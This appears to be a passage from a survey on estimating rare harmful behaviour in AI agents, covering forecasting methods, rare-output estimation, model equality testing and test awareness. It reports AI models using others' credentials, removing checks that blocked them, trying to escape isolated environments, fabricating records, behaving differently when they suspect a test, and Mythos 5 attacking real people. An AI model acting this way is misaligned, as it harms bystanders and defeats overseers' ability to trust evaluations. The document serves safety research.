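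For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst 1 in 10,000 queries would then have a probability of at least 0.2%, and the worst 1 in 100,000 at least 1.7%.

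A developer can use the line to forecast three things. One is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Another is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold. The third is the probability that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour:

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

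Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They then made forecasts from at most 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the actual results on much larger sets. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

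| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which would be of little use for setting a limit. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence, and the line was too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%.

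Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

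They also tested the method on queries that were not designed to cause trouble. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a health or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of choosing that option was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The errors were larger, 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the bell curve, on the questions a developer most needs to forecast, where no set of instructions in the small sample had made the model prefer the bad option.

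The method corrects only for the number of queries. It assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution, but people who want to misuse a model will change their queries once they learn what works. The line also depends on only ten data points, and the tests extended it by a factor of at most 1,000. The courier's manager couldn't use the method with ordinary recordings, because each one shows only whether the vase broke, not how likely it was to break. The manager would have to replay each situation many times.

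### Estimating one very small probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the narrower problem of estimating the probability that a model will produce one particular token (a word or part of a word), given a precise description of the inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, so simply counting how often the token appeared would almost always give zero. To find the correct probabilities, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which was feasible because their three models were tiny, with one, two and four layers.

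They compared two approaches. The first is importance sampling, which the courier's manager used by shutting the door in half the test runs and correcting for it afterwards. Here a program looks for inputs that make the rare token more likely, samples more of them, and gives each a smaller weight. One version adjusts each position in the input separately. Another changes one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

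The second approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding any input that produces the token. In its main version, the program records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs the first part of every record with the second part of every other. From 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the program counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

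To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, so it penalises false reassurance more than false alarm. Both versions of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than simple counting. Adjusting each position separately worked best on the smaller models, and changing one token at a time worked best on the larger ones.

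Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating outputs as random. The same might be true of a harmful behaviour with a well-hidden trigger.

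Their experiments were very different from the situations in which an agent causes side effects. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the behaviour was a single token, whereas an agent does damage through a long series of actions in a world that responds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new family of loss functions and a method that splits a rare event into stages, then multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million could consist of eight stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each of those.

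### Searching for failures

The search for inputs that cause rare failures is older than today's language models. Jones and colleagues cite 2018 work on autonomous driving by Uesato and colleagues as a forerunner of their own. Language models now often do the searching too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for faults in its models. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment and fabricated records without telling the user.

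A search like this doesn't give a failure rate by itself. Jones and colleagues note that it may find failures too rare to matter in use, or miss common ones because it didn't cover the inputs that cause them. Wu and Hilton point out that any search method can also estimate a rate if the program can calculate how often the search produces each input relative to ordinary use.

Forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many queries and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. In 63% of cases, the forecasts correctly identified the model that would find the more dangerous query, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

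### A replaced policy

If the maker updates the courier robot's software without telling anyone, the manager's recordings show only how the robot behaved before the update. The manager can look for such a change with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind for language models that people use over the internet. Several companies may offer the same published model, and to save money a company might store its weights less precisely, a change known as quantization. It might also add a hidden watermark to the text or train the model further. Customers see only the answers. The test compares them with answers from a copy the customer trusts, or from the same service at an earlier date:

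1. The tester chooses some prompts and collects answers to them from both sources.
2. A program measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. It calculates the distance between the sources as (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).
4. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference.

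Suppose the courier's old software turns left at a junction half the time and the new software turns left 80% of the time. Two choices by the old software match with probability 0.5, two by the new software with probability 0.68, and one choice from each with probability 0.5. The distance between them is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For two copies of the old software, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

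A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test's median power was 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, but its power was much lower for the mildest form of quantization. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting extra training after only 42 steps, even when that training was on code and the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It almost always detected when a completely different model gave the answers, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs of models from the same family.

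Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, using a stricter threshold that allows 1% false alarms. They found that 11 differed from the published models. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different developer, did.

The test compares only answers to the same prompt. The courier's manager should likewise compare what the robot does in the same state, because whole runs from before and after the new door closer would differ greatly even though the robot is the same.

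A pass also doesn't show that nothing important has changed. Suppose an update replaces the courier that waits at a shut door with the one that takes the detour, and the manager has 300 runs from before the update and 300 from after it. There is only a 60% chance that both sets include a shut door, and unless both do, the manager can't compare how the two couriers respond to one. A cleverer test could not make up for the missing runs, by the argument about states that never come up. If the manager can shut the door, one run before the update and one after it are enough. Gao and colleagues' testers could choose their prompts in the same way, but 25 prompts will miss a change that affects only unusual requests.

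A detected difference may also be harmless. An update could change the courier's route through an empty hall without affecting its behaviour near the vase, so it makes sense to repeat the side-effect test after a positive result. A positive result may also be a false alarm. A manager who runs the two-sample test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

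*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the service but typically 100 from the tester's own copy. It ranks the service's answer against the copy's answers by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. This test requires the copy's probabilities, whereas Gao and colleagues' test needs only the text.

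### Agents that recognise a test

The same policy can behave differently in a test than in later use, because its input includes the agent's history of observations. A test may contain clues that the agent is being tested, such as invented data or an obstacle that looks too convenient. If the agent responds to these clues, its test runs show only what it does when they are present. The tester could not distinguish between two policies that differ only when the clues are absent, however many test runs they collected.

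Recent language models often notice these clues. OpenAI has found that they get better at it with each generation, as Infobae reports.

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave no differently. To find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, a tester has to compare how the model behaves when it suspects one and when it doesn't.

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 5% of real ones. If it does harm in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't, its rate of harm will be about 0.29% in test runs and 1.9% in real ones. If it does harm in 2% of runs whether or not it suspects a test, both rates will be 2%.

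Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that examine the model's internal values to look for signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the score meant that this belief was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell in which direction to correct the test results.

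Infobae reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they were more likely to mention in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

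What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the cases that led to a wrong guess may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen add that the test cases only roughly matched the real ones.

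A test can therefore overstate harm as well as understate it. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) also reports evidence from models built for research that behaviour can depend on oversight. Measurements of test awareness may also be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

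A model that misbehaves because it thinks the situation is simulated can still do real damage. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The study of warnings is only a reason not to assume that such behaviour is as common in use as it is in a test.

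More realistic tests should bring sampled runs closer to later behaviour, but the next generation of models may recognise a test scenario that earlier models took for real. OpenAI found that models can recognise even tests built from real conversations, because simulated tool replies contain inconsistencies. Recordings of the agent at work avoid this problem, but any harm they show has already happened.

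Wu and Hilton also suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs wide enough to include everything the model might meet in use. Each real input would then be very unlikely in the test, but not impossible. If each real input were at least a millionth as likely in the test as in use, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 real cases would have a probability of at least 1 in a billion in the test, which is at the lower end of the range they could estimate for single tokens in tiny models. The tester would also need a very strict definition of a catastrophe, because a harmless model might otherwise meet the definition by accident on some of so many inputs.
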